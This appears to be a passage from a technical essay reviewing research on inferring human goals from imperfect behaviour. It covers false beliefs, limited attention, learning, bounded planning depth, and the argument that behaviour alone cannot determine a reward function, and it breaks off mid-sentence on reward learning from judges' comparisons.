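A person can also have false beliefs about matters of degree, such as how far a car will skid or how fast she is moving, and act on them hundreds of times. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) model an agent that acts optimally given its own picture of the world, which may be wrong. They developed the method to study animals in neuroscience experiments, where behaviour that looks poor to the experimenter may be a good answer to the problem the animal thinks it faces.

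The test task is a virtual reality game. A target called a firefly flashes briefly on the ground, and the agent earns a reward if it steers to where the firefly was and stops close enough. The agent cannot see the firefly for most of the journey and senses its own movement imperfectly, so it has to keep estimating its own position.

Suppose an agent believes that its controls move it 25 per cent farther than they do. Whenever a firefly appears 10 metres away, the agent will travel 8 metres and stop, certain that it has reached the firefly. An observer that assumed the agent's beliefs were correct would see it reliably stop 2 metres short, and might conclude that it prefers to stay that far from fireflies.

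To infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, the observer needs to know how an agent would act under each possible set of beliefs. Solving the planning problem separately for every set would be very slow. Daptardar and colleagues instead train a neural network once, on agents with many different beliefs, so that it can produce a near-optimal policy for any beliefs in that range. The observer then adjusts its estimate of the agent's beliefs in small steps to make the observed actions as probable as possible.

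They tested the method on simulated agents whose beliefs they had chosen, so they could check the answers. In a version of the game where the agent moved only along a line, the observer had to estimate how strongly the agent thought its controls worked and how much random drift it expected. In the full version, the observer had to estimate separate strengths for moving and turning. The estimates almost always matched the true values to within the uncertainty expected from the amount of data. The observer also tracked where each agent thought it was from moment to moment.

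These are good results, but the tests recovered beliefs, not rewards. Daptardar and colleagues note that inferring both at once is generally ill-posed, though it becomes possible if the model is constrained enough. They also warn that fitting the model to a real animal would not show that the animal is rational in the way they assume.

Wrong beliefs can also distort other kinds of evidence, such as feedback. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) consider a person who gives feedback on a robot's behaviour but is mistaken about what the robot can do. Suppose a passenger thinks a self-driving car can stop much faster than it can, and complains that it brakes too early. If the car assumes that she understands its brakes, it may decide that she enjoys driving dangerously close to other people.

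However, a person's uncertainty can also help the observer. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and prove that harder decisions can reveal more about what they want. For example, a doctor who considers missing an illness c times as bad as treating a healthy person should treat anyone whose probability of illness is above 1/(1 + c). If every patient has either a 1 per cent or a 99 per cent chance of being ill, she will treat only the second group for any c between 1/99 and 99, so the observer learns almost nothing about c from her decisions. If the patients' chances vary more and she starts treating at 20 per cent, the observer can infer that c is 4.

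The example assumes that the observer knows what the doctor believes about each patient, but the result does not require the doctor to decide perfectly. It also gives the number of decisions an observer needs to see when she does not.

### Drivers who overlook the ice

A person can also go wrong by leaving something out of her plans. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) build an observer for people with limited attention, using resource rationality to model how those people plan.

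In this model, a driver first chooses which objects to keep in mind and then plans as if nothing else existed. The value of a choice is the reward that the resulting plan would actually earn, minus 1 for each object kept in mind. When the driver is overtaking on a motorway, keeping track of a car in the next lane raises this value, because a plan that ignored the car could end in a crash. Keeping track of a car parked on the verge lowers the value by 1, because the best plan is the same without it.

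The researchers also add biases that come from experience. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look for ice by habit, while someone from southern California may hardly think of it. Each type of object has a number representing the driver's bias, which is positive if the driver is more likely to notice that type and negative if less likely. The observer estimates these numbers by finding the values that make the observed driving most probable, considering every set of objects the driver might have had in mind.

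Banerjee and colleagues first tried this in a simple grid. A simulated driver earns 100 points for reaching a goal, loses 100 for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and has a 40 per cent chance of slipping sideways on ice. They generated 1,000 drivers with different biases and gave the observer 125 drives by each. It recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but those about parked cars much less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that nearly every driver watches for them, whatever her bias, so the bias has little effect on her driving. An observer will tend to learn most about the least harmful biases, at least when people notice what matters most.

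They then asked whether ordinary IRL could explain the same kind of behaviour without a model of attention. They took 100 drives by a driver who tended to ignore ice and gave the IRL observer the true rewards. The observer could also adjust the driver's noise and discounting, and could represent a liking for ice by adding a bonus for driving on ice, or on ice between cones.

Even so, IRL could not reproduce the driving. The real driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often. The best-fitting IRL driver crossed the first patch but mostly avoided the second. It also behaved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A driver who does not see the ice and a driver who enjoys it will both drive over it, but they otherwise behave differently, and here the difference was large enough to detect. The comparison covers only one scenario and a few ways of changing the reward, so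 a more elaborate reward function might have worked.

A further test used ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads by the self-driving car company Waymo. A trained computer driver controlled one car and considered only one other vehicle at a time when planning, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. The observer had to infer how the headings and motion of other vehicles affected which one the driver noticed. It recovered these biases reliably for 215 such drivers, from about 12 minutes of driving each.

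In both settings the researchers knew the true biases, so they could check the observer's answers. But they also gave the observer the rewards, and no human did the driving. They propose inferring rewards and attention together as one extension. Inverse rational control was also tested against known answers, but the observer had to infer a limit, not a goal. Evans and colleagues had their observer infer goals and limits together, but they had no known answers to check its inferences against.

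### People who are still learning

People also get better at choosing with practice. Someone who has just started watching films may try comedies, documentaries and thrillers before learning that she likes thrillers best. Her early choices are partly experiments, so an observer that assumed they all reflected her taste would misjudge it.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer in this situation if it sees only her choices and never how much she enjoys them. The answer depends on what the observer assumes about how she learns.

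One assumption is that she is a *no-regret* learner. Her regret after T choices is the total reward she would have had from always making the best choice, minus the total she actually had:

Regret(T) = T × R(best) − [R(a₁) + R(a₂) + … + R(a_T)]

She is no-regret if this total grows more slowly than T, so that her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. She may make any number of mistakes, in any pattern, as long as they eventually become rare or trivial.

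An observer can then learn her favourite by assuming at each step that she likes best whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her regret is at most f(T), the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 + f(T). The bound holds because the observer repeats her mistakes one step late and adds at most one of its own at the start. A similar result holds when her situation changes from step to step, with the 1 replaced by the number of possible situations.

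This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an observer that follows the rule copies the person and so does no better than she does while she is learning. It also finds out nothing reliable about her other preferences, and no better rule could fix this. Suppose she always watches thrillers, right from the start. She has no regret if thrillers are the only films she enjoys, and none if she enjoys all films equally. Her choices are the same in both cases, so no observer can tell the cases apart, and its estimate of her rewards must stay wrong in at least one of them, however long it watches. If the cinema stopped showing thrillers, the observer would not know what to suggest.

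The paper's more positive result uses a different assumption. Here the learner has an estimate of how good each option is, chooses by the Boltzmann rule according to that estimate, and gradually corrects it towards the truth. The observer counts how often she has chosen each option and takes logarithms:

estimated reward of a = (1/β) × [log(share of a) − average log share] + a constant

If she has chosen thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent, and β is 1, the observer estimates that she values thrillers 0.69 more than comedies and comedies 1.10 more than documentaries. Her early choices distort these estimates, but their share of the total shrinks as she makes more choices.

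With high probability, the observer's total error stays within the theorem's bound, counting from the point when the person observed has tried every option at least once. If her own total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's grows only slightly faster than that, provided that no option becomes vanishingly rare. The observer's average error therefore goes to zero, and should fall to roughly a tenth of its earlier value after a hundred times as many choices. The bound is looser when she seldom chooses some option, because the observer then has little evidence about it.

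The observer succeeds in this case because the person never stops making mistakes. Even when her estimates are perfect, she occasionally watches a documentary, and how often she does so reveals how much she likes them. A no-regret learner can settle on her favourite, after which her choices no longer provide this information.

These mathematical results take the true reward function as given and measure the observer's error against it. They hold for people only to the extent that people learn in one of the two ways described. The paper acknowledges that the Boltzmann learner is not a realistic model of human limits, because she would eventually have to value every option perfectly, and it leaves more realistic learners to future work. If Alice set out for the café every day but always ended up in the doughnut shop, she would fit neither assumption. Her regret would grow with every lunch.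 An observer that guessed her goal from her last choice would keep offering her doughnuts when she wanted to go to the café.

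## Modelling how far ahead a person can plan

Some mistakes happen because a person stops thinking too soon. A chess player may know the rules, see the whole board and want to win, but still lose her queen because she looked three moves ahead and the trap was five moves deep. The agent in the two-exit maze made the same kind of mistake when it settled for the blue exit. An observer can account for this by modelling the agent as a planner whose search can stop early. It then infers which goal and *inference budget*, the amount of computation the agent spends before it acts, together best explain the behaviour.

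Some researchers test whether such an observer can predict what the agent does next, and others test whether it can name the agent's goal. An observer can do one without the other. Somebody who has seen a man catch the 8.10 train every weekday can predict that he will catch it tomorrow without knowing whether he is going to work or visiting his mother in hospital. A friend who knows about the hospital may still fail to guess which streets he takes from the station. Prediction is much easier to test because it needs only a record of what people did, whereas a test of goal inference needs a goal that the researchers know and the observer does not. Most of the results on real people are therefore about prediction.

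### Planning a little, acting, then planning again

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built an observer for agents that plan as they go along. They call the method *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*. The agent it assumes never works out the whole route in advance. It searches for a while, picks a promising position that it has found and makes a partial plan for getting there. It follows this plan until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, and then it searches again. The model is a chain that repeats at every step:

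goal → partial plan → action → new situation

The goal stays the same throughout. The partial plan depends on the goal, the current situation and what remains of the previous plan. This plan specifies the action for that situation.

The search budget is the number of positions the agent examines before it settles on a partial plan. It varies at random, as if the agent tossed a weighted coin after each position, with a 5 per cent chance of "stop", and gave up searching at the second "stop". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used these settings in their main tests, and they give an average budget of 38 positions. About one search in ten covers fewer than 10 positions, and about one in thirty covers 100 or more.

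The agent also needs some idea of which positions are promising. The model uses a standard search method called A*, which scores each position by adding the steps needed to reach it to a rough estimate of the steps that remain. In a maze, the estimate may be the number of squares between the agent and its goal, ignoring the walls. The agent chooses which position to examine next according to

P(examine s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

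where f(s) is the position's score and γ sets how erratic the search is. This has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, but it puts the noise in the agent's thinking and leaves its actions to follow from the plan. With γ = 0.1, the agent is about 22,000 times less likely to examine a position that looks one step worse, so most of its mistakes come from the short search and the crude estimate.

The estimate solves a problem with earlier models of short-sighted agents, which gave no value to anything beyond the agent's horizon. In those models, if the only reward is a gem twenty steps away, an agent that sees five steps ahead has no reason to go one way rather than another. With the estimate, it can head for a position that looks closer to the gem.

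The observer keeps a sample of guesses, each pairing a goal with a plan, because calculating the probability of every possible series of partial plans would take far too long. This method is called a *particle filter*. After each move, the observer compares every guess with what it saw and updates the guess's weight. If a guess puts the agent one square away from its real position, its weight falls by a factor of about 3,000. The observer does new planning only when a guessed plan has run out, and it then extends the plan by running the same limited search that it attributes to the agent. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight that belongs to guesses with that goal.

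Because wrong guesses lose weight so quickly, the true goal can disappear from the sample after one surprising move. To bring it back, the observer drops the least likely guesses, copies the others and alters some of the copies. It may give a copy a new goal close to the agent's current position, or return to the point where the guess went wrong and plan again from there.

### Four tasks with a list of goals

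Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the observer on four tasks. In Taxi, the agent carries a passenger across a small grid. In Doors, Keys & Gems, it collects keys, each of which opens one door, to reach one of three gems. In Block Words, it stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and in Intrusion Detection, it carries out one of 20 sets of attacks on a group of servers. The observer has the list of possible goals and has to work out which one the agent is pursuing.

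They compared it with three other observers. The first used the Boltzmann rule and had to estimate the value of every action under every goal before the agent moved. It did so by sampling situations from the whole task, but these samples cover very little of a task like Intrusion Detection, which has about 10³⁰ situations. The second also used the Boltzmann rule, but it could see the test paths beforehand and concentrate on the situations in them. A real observer could not do that while watching someone, but the comparison shows how the rule performs when computation is less of an obstacle. The third used plan recognition, which finds the shortest plan for each goal and treats a path as exponentially less likely the more its length exceeds that plan's.

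The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of an imperfect path.

| Task | Possible goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Boltzmann rule | Boltzmann rule, test paths seen beforehand | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 79% | 100% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 70% | 33% | 75% | 83% |
| Block Words | 5 | 97% | 53% | 93% | 100% |
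| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 80% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

Sequential Inverse Plan Search easily beat the ordinary Boltzmann observer in three of the four tasks, largely because the Boltzmann observer could not finish its calculations. But plan recognition did best in all four, although it does not model a search budget. This is surprising because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the imperfect paths from their own model of a limited planner, with the settings that their observer assumed. An exact calculation with the right model should do at least as well as any other method on average. The shortfall presumably comes from the approximation, since their observer kept only ten guesses for each goal.

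Plan recognition needed up to 30 times as much computation, so it would have trouble keeping up with an agent in real time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that simple accuracy is a misleading measure because it conceals how each observer's estimate of the goal changes as the agent acts. Their other reason is that the agent can always recover from a mistake in most of the four tasks, so an observer may infer the goal well enough by counting wasted steps.

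### Plans that fail

The method has an advantage when the agent makes its own goal unreachable. In one example, the agent needs two keys from the bottom of the maze to reach the blue gem. It picks up a single key elsewhere, walks past the door to the red gem and uses the key on the first door on the way to the blue gem, which leaves it unable to reach any gem.

Sequential Inverse Plan Search infers that the goal is the blue gem when the agent turns towards that door, and this inference does not change after the agent's mistake. It models the agent as ignoring doors when judging distance, so a short search often produces a plan to walk towards the gem and unlock whatever is in the way.

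The Boltzmann observer rates red as most likely, even after seeing the agent's path up to that point. Spending the last key on that door is a mistake whichever gem the agent wants, so it is poor evidence for any of them. Once every gem is out of reach, all actions have the same value, so further actions don't change the observer's estimate. Plan recognition assumes that a route to the goal always exists, and when none does, it gives each gem a probability of one third. In a second failed plan, where the agent also wants the blue gem, plan recognition infers yellow because that is the only gem the agent can still get.

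An observer trying to help people would often meet cases like this. If someone has locked herself out of the house and has no good way in, the observer should still be able to tell that she wanted to go in. However, the failed plans are a handful of examples that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed for the purpose. To handle them, the observer also needs its method of reviving lost guesses, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as hard to tune and left out of the accuracy tests.

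They also asked a few people to judge which gem the agent wanted in ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. (The paper gives the number as eight in one place and five in another.) The new observer's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer that had seen the paths. In one path, the agent turned back to fetch a second key. People and the new observer quickly switched to the blue gem, while the Boltzmann observer kept favouring yellow, because the Boltzmann rule makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its own moves at random. The new observer is therefore more like a human judge, which is partly a drawback if people overrate one another's rationality.

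A better test used real people's plans. Five people each received a series of problems, each with a goal, and the observer inferred the goals from their moves. It ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time for the gems, where guessing would give 33 per cent, and 73 per cent for the block words, where guessing would give 20 per cent. This is direct evidence of goal inference from human behaviour, though from only five people and with a short list of possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report no results for the other observers on the same human data, so the test does not show that modelling the search budget improved accuracy.

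The observer's assumption about how a person judges which positions are promising may matter as much as its assumption about her planning budget. When the agent in Block Words judged positions by a crude estimate that only counted the missing parts of the word, an observer that assumed a better estimate found the true goal 43 per cent of the time. An observer that assumed the same crude estimate did no better, at 37 per cent. An agent with so little guidance moves almost at random, and even a correct model of a person's limits cannot recover information about her goal that her behaviour does not contain.

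The list of goals is the most serious restriction, because nobody can list everything that a person might want. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) replaces the list with a vision-language model, an AI system that handles both images and text. A robot watches one to three demonstrations of a task, such as putting utensils upright in a pot in order of size. The model then writes possible goals as short computer programs. A planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstrations would be if that were the goal, and the model uses the scores to write better programs.

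Zandonati and colleagues then had the robot pursue the inferred goal in new layouts with new objects. After one demonstration, it succeeded 34 percentage points more often than a system without the planner's scores, and after three, 28 points more often. This tests goal inference fairly well, since copying the demonstrator's movements would not work in a new layout. The method greatly extends the range of goals an observer can consider. But it assumes that the demonstrator plans almost perfectly, with Boltzmann noise in the choice of plan and in the movements that carry it out, so we learn little from it about people who don't plan far ahead.

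### Stopping the same search at different points

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose the distribution of search budgets themselves. Jacob and colleagues instead have the observer infer the budget along with the reward function, using what they call a *latent inference budget model*. "Latent" means that nobody observes the budget directly.

Each agent has its own distribution over budgets and draws a new budget every time it acts. The probability that it takes action a in situation s is

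P(a | s) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, R, b)

where the sum runs over every budget b, and R is the reward function. The observer adjusts R and each agent's budget probabilities until the recorded actions are as probable as possible.

Suppose a walker comes to a fork in a path. The left branch seems better if she looks one or two steps ahead, and the right branch seems better if she looks three. She looks one step ahead 50 per cent of the time, two steps 30 per cent and three steps 20 per cent, and she follows her own conclusion with probability 0.9. She therefore goes left with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If she goes right, the observer's probability that she looked three steps ahead rises from 0.20 to 0.69. The observer can draw this conclusion only because it knows what she wants. Otherwise, her turn to the right might mean that she preferred what lay in that direction.

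Jacob and colleagues assume that the agent uses an *anytime algorithm*, a procedure that one can interrupt at any moment and still get an answer. This lets the observer compute the sum without running a separate simulation for every budget. The algorithm works in small steps that each take about the same amount of computation and build on the one before. A search that looks 20 steps ahead has already looked 1, 2 and 3 steps ahead, so the observer can run it once and note which action the agent would have chosen at each stage. Separate searches for budgets of 1 to 20 would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps, while the single search takes 20.

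The model can represent only mistakes that come from stopping a search early, because the observer must already know the order in which the agent considers options and infers only where the agent stops. A chess player who learned a bad move from a book and plays it from habit is not cutting a good search short, so no search budget would describe her correctly.

### Mazes, colours and chess

In the maze experiment, each maze had five exits with different values to the agent. The observer had to infer both these values and how far ahead each agent searched. With the new model, it recovered the search depths almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' moves. Assuming that every agent searched to a depth of 20 gave the right move only 16 per cent of the time, so inferring the depth clearly helped.

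The experiment provides less evidence about inferring goals. Jacob and colleagues compared the inferred depths with the true ones and concluded that the remaining prediction errors came entirely from the values the observer had assigned to the exits. Some of the errors must also have come from chance, because the simulated agents chose their moves partly at random. But if the explanation is even mostly right, the observer learned the agents' limits much better than it learned their goals, even though the agents behaved exactly as the model assumed.

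Their second experiment does test whether an observer can work out what real people mean. It uses records of 46,994 rounds of a game in which one player describes one of three colours so that a partner can pick it. If two of the colours are purplish and the speaker means the bluer one, a speaker who simply names the colour will say "purple", while one who considers how the partner would interpret that may say "blue". Here the budget is the number of steps of such reasoning. The records include the intended colour, so the researchers could check the observer's answer.

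Modelling the budget made almost no difference to accuracy. With a separate budget for each level of player skill, the observer identified the intended colour 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 per cent for a version with Boltzmann noise and 83.3 per cent for a version that took every description literally. With a separate budget for each level of difficulty, it scored 82.7 per cent, slightly below the Boltzmann version's 83.5 per cent. Jacob and colleagues point out that the literal version already does well because it has access to all three colours. The inferred budgets were still plausible. The weakest players appeared to speak literally, while stronger ones sometimes considered how their partner would understand them.

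The third experiment is about chess, where the model fits real players' choices best. Jacob and colleagues model each player as using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time and concentrates on the moves that look best so far. The budget is the number of positions the search explores. Before fitting the budgets, they trained a neural network on about 6 million human moves to suggest the moves people tend to play and estimate who was winning.

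The network alone, which amounts to imitation, predicted 42.06 per cent of players' moves. Adding a search with the same fixed budget for every player raised this to 43.64 per cent, and inferring a separate distribution of budgets for each range of player ratings raised it to 44.17 per cent. A rival model, which kept the budget fixed and instead fitted how closely the search followed typical human moves, reached 43.77 per cent. Most of the improvement over imitation came from adding search. Inferring the budget gave four more correct predictions per thousand moves than the rival model.

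The inferred budgets are more impressive than the gain in accuracy. They rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, from games played in a minute or less to slow classical ones. The model doesn't require stronger players to have larger budgets, so this is good evidence that the budget measures something like depth of thought.

This result is no evidence about inferring goals, because the model treated every player as wanting to win. That assumption is safe for most games between strangers, but not for a father who lets his daughter win by leaving his queen undefended. An observer that assumes he wants to win has to attribute the move to a very short search or a rare slip, and the longer he plays this way, the less far ahead he will seem to plan. The observer would have mistaken his goal for a limit on his planning, the reverse of the mistake in the cancer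 example.

### Looking further ahead in some situations than in others

A person's foresight may also change from moment to moment. A pedestrian might think several steps ahead while waiting at the kerb, but hardly at all once a car is coming at her. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, State-Conditional Adversarial IRL (SC-AIRL).

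The method extends adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which trains two programs against each other. One learns to tell a person's actions from those of a simulated agent, and its outputs supply a reward function that is higher for actions that look like the person's. The other, the simulated agent, learns to maximise this reward. As both improve, the agent's behaviour should come to resemble the person's, and the reward function should come to describe what the person seems to be pursuing. The standard version assumes that the person considers rewards arbitrarily far into the future.

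Kim and colleagues replace the single simulated agent with several that share one reward function but look different distances ahead. Each agent adds up the rewards over its own number of steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything after that. A further program, the *router*, then looks at the current situation and assigns a probability to each depth:

P(a | s) = Σ P(h | s) × πʰ(a | s)

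Here πʰ is the policy of the agent that plans to depth h. In the latent inference budget model, the probabilities depend on who is acting. In this approach, a separate model for each participant makes them depend on the situation as well. The researchers train the agents and the reward function before fitting the router to the person's choices.

"Depth" has a looser meaning in this method than in the maze or chess experiments. Kim and colleagues explain that if each agent's estimate of later rewards were perfect, an agent that added up 2 steps and one that added up 10 would judge actions the same way on average. The depths matter because the estimates are imperfect. They therefore call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight. Experiments could test this proxy by, for example, putting people under time pressure.

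They tried the method on two computer games. In one, 52 people each had 30 seconds at a time to cross a series of busy roads. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. The agents in the first game planned 2 to 10 steps ahead, and those in the second planned 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's in maps and traffic scenes set aside for testing.

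| Model | Pedestrian crossing | Highway driving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several depths, with the mix fixed at the start of each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL, with the mix changing by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

SC-AIRL predicted people's actions about 10 percentage points better than standard adversarial IRL in the first game and 9 points better in the second. The intermediate models suggest that a single limited planning depth accounted for more than half of the gain in the crossing game and just over a quarter on the highway. Nearly half of the highway gain appeared only when the mix of depths could change with the situation.

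Plain imitation still predicted better in both games. On the highway, the drivers did nothing at 79.4 per cent of the steps, so a model that always predicted "do nothing" would have matched imitation and beaten SC-AIRL. When the models played the games themselves, SC-AIRL came slightly closer to people's success rates on average. In the crossing game, its success rate differed from each person's by an average of 17.8 percentage points, compared with 19.0 for imitation. For clearing the highway of cars to overtake, the average differences were 11.9 and 14.1 points.

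The inferred depths also showed some connection with personality, but the evidence was fragile. On the highway, people who scored higher for impulsive action changed their depth more when a car was close ahead (a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for how well they played). But the drivers' ranking on this measure varied considerably between training runs, and the corresponding result for pedestrians was not statistically significant. Anxious pedestrians varied their depth somewhat less than others, but this result was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment.

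SC-AIRL learned mostly the same reward function as standard adversarial IRL, which is the important comparison for goal inference. For each participant, Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that the two methods assigned to the same actions. The average correlation was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. When they trained SC-AIRL twice from different random starting points, the correlations between the two resulting reward functions were about 0.80 for pedestrians and 0.87 for drivers. Changing the model of the planner therefore altered the inferred reward only slightly more than running the same method again.

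The reward functions seem to capture more than habit. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing game into ten kinds of situation, based on the part of the road and how close the nearest car was. Both methods inferred a higher reward for stepping forward than for standing still in all ten, although people stood still more often than they stepped forward in six of them. One would expect this pattern from people who want to cross but wait for a gap. Standard adversarial IRL produced this result without any limit on planning depth.

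The researchers also supplied part of the goal. During training, they gave each simulated pedestrian the game's own bonus for finishing and penalty for being hit, so the method did not have to infer from behaviour alone that people want to avoid being hit.

The agreement between the two methods might mean that an observer can learn what people want in these games without knowing how far ahead they look. But the methods share most of their assumptions, so they could also agree because they misjudge people in the same way. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have found the participants' true rewards. They treat the reward function as a description of each person's behaviour within one game, and they advise against applying it to an environment that works differently, which a system for helping someone cross a real road would have to do.

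## The argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal goals

The observers described so far had too little data, too little time or too short a list of possible planners. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered whether more data and faster computers would solve these problems by imagining an observer with unlimited amounts of both. He concluded that the hardest part of the problem would remain.

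### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano gives the observer unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table covers even situations she will never meet, so watching her longer would add nothing. The observer only has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what she wants. He calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because a real observer would have only incomplete data and limited computing power. He thinks the problem is wide open and would still be very hard if the person lived in a toy universe and made only simple decisions.

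Engineers normally improve a model of behaviour by making its predictions more accurate, but that does not help here. A machine that acted on perfect predictions of a person would only imitate her, walking to the blue exit whenever she did.

To do better, it has to identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. A woman might phone her mother every Sunday and leave her umbrella on the train every time it rains. A machine that ran her life for her should presumably keep the phone calls and stop losing the umbrellas. But the table records both habits in the same way, and a model that classed the phone calls as the mistake would predict her behaviour just as well. Christiano calls the model of mistakes "the main affair" because it determines which habits the machine keeps or discards.

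He doubts that anyone could write such a model by hand. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolved because they aided reproduction, and he expects that fully describing how those decisions depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be about as hard as fully describing human behaviour. Machine learning does not obviously help, because it needs a score to optimise. Predictions can be scored on accuracy, but nobody has a score for how well a model separates the good part of a decision from the bad part.

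Christiano grants that the problem can be solved in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He does not expect this to hold for designing a city or running a company. He also expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, so he is concerned with what would still be missing once we have them.

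### A one-line proof

Christiano gives reasons to think the problem is hard. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without further assumptions it has no unique solution. They too assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, along with how the environment works. They call any decomposition of the policy a *compatible* pair. Their first theorem has two halves:

1. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
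2. For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first half, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. An observer can therefore start from any goal and find a planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour. The second half is true by definition, since a planner can produce a policy only if some reward function leads it to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial and regard the result as a case of the philosopher David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is, with the person's behaviour as what is and her reward function as what ought to be.

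The theorem does not seem to depend on allowing a planner that ignores its reward function, which hardly counts as planning, because this is only one of three extreme cases that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They call these cases *degenerate* pairs of a planner and a reward function. In the first, the *indifferent planner* always produces the observed policy, and the reward is zero for everything. In the second, the *greedy planner* takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 for anything else. In the third, the *anti-greedy planner* takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else.

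Less extreme pairs cause just as much trouble. For any planner p, let its negative, −p, be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p given −R behaves exactly like p given R, because the two minus signs cancel. So every plausible account of a person has a counterpart that fits her behaviour equally well, in which she wants the opposite and acts against what she wants.

The agent in the two-exit maze went to the blue exit when the orange one was hard to find, and to the orange exit when both were in view. The following five pairs are among those compatible with this behaviour, if we ignore the agent's occasional slips.

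| What the agent wants | How it plans | Help in the hard maze | Help in the easy maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Looks a few steps ahead for the exit it likes more | Point it to orange | Leave it alone |
| Blue | Looks a few steps ahead for the exit it likes less | Leave it alone | Send it to blue |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed script | Makes no difference | Makes no difference |
| To do exactly what it does | Takes the most rewarding action | Leave it alone | Leave it alone |
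| To do anything except what it does | Takes the least rewarding action | Turn it away from blue | Turn it away from orange |

Every row predicts the same walk to the blue exit, and if the pairs are extended to cover every other maze, every row predicts the same behaviour in those too. Most people would pick the first row without noticing that they had made a choice.

The flexible observer in that example gave a probability of 0.83 that the agent preferred orange. It could do this because its list contained only planners that try to get what the agent wants. Suppose it also considers a reversed version of each planner, which tries to avoid what the agent wants, and thinks the two versions equally likely. Behaviour that supports "prefers orange" with an ordinary planner gives equal support to "prefers blue" with the reversed one. The probability that the agent prefers orange is then 0.5, and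 it stays at 0.5 even after a thousand mazes. If the observer instead starts by giving the reversed planners a probability of 10 per cent, it ends at 0.77 for orange, and no behaviour in any maze will change the 10 per cent.

### How this differs from older ambiguities

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew that behaviour does not fully determine the reward function, even when they assume they know the planner. Doubling every reward, for instance, does not change which actions are best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that a larger family of rewards all lead to the same behaviour. These rewards can be built by assigning an arbitrary number to each situation, then adding to the reward when the agent moves to a higher number and subtracting from it when the agent moves to a lower one. After discounting for delay, the total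 of these adjustments depends only on where the agent starts, so they give it no reason to change its route.

Rawat and Rust give an example from this family. If the agent chooses with standard random noise, an observer can always set the reward for an action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. This fits the behaviour perfectly because it rewards the agent for doing whatever it usually does. It closely resembles the greedy pair, and it makes wrong predictions when the environment changes. For example, if a woman is walking to a bus stop, her estimated reward is high for each step in that direction, because the estimate mixes what she expects to gain later with what she enjoys now. If the council moves the stop, the estimate implies that she will keep walking to the old one.

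This kind of ambiguity is fairly mild. All the rewards in the family make the same course of action best in the environment where the observer watched her, and Rawat and Rust note that experiments in other environments could narrow them down. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the ambiguity they describe may remain even with more environments, because the competing pairs can predict the same behaviour in all of them. The rewards in those pairs can still have completely different implications for what would be good for her.

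The same problem affects the comparisons that engineers use to train chatbots. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers a judge who says which of two answers is better, but who may not be paying full attention and may have a default, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. In its model,

log-odds of choosing A over B = attention × (reward of A − reward of B) + default

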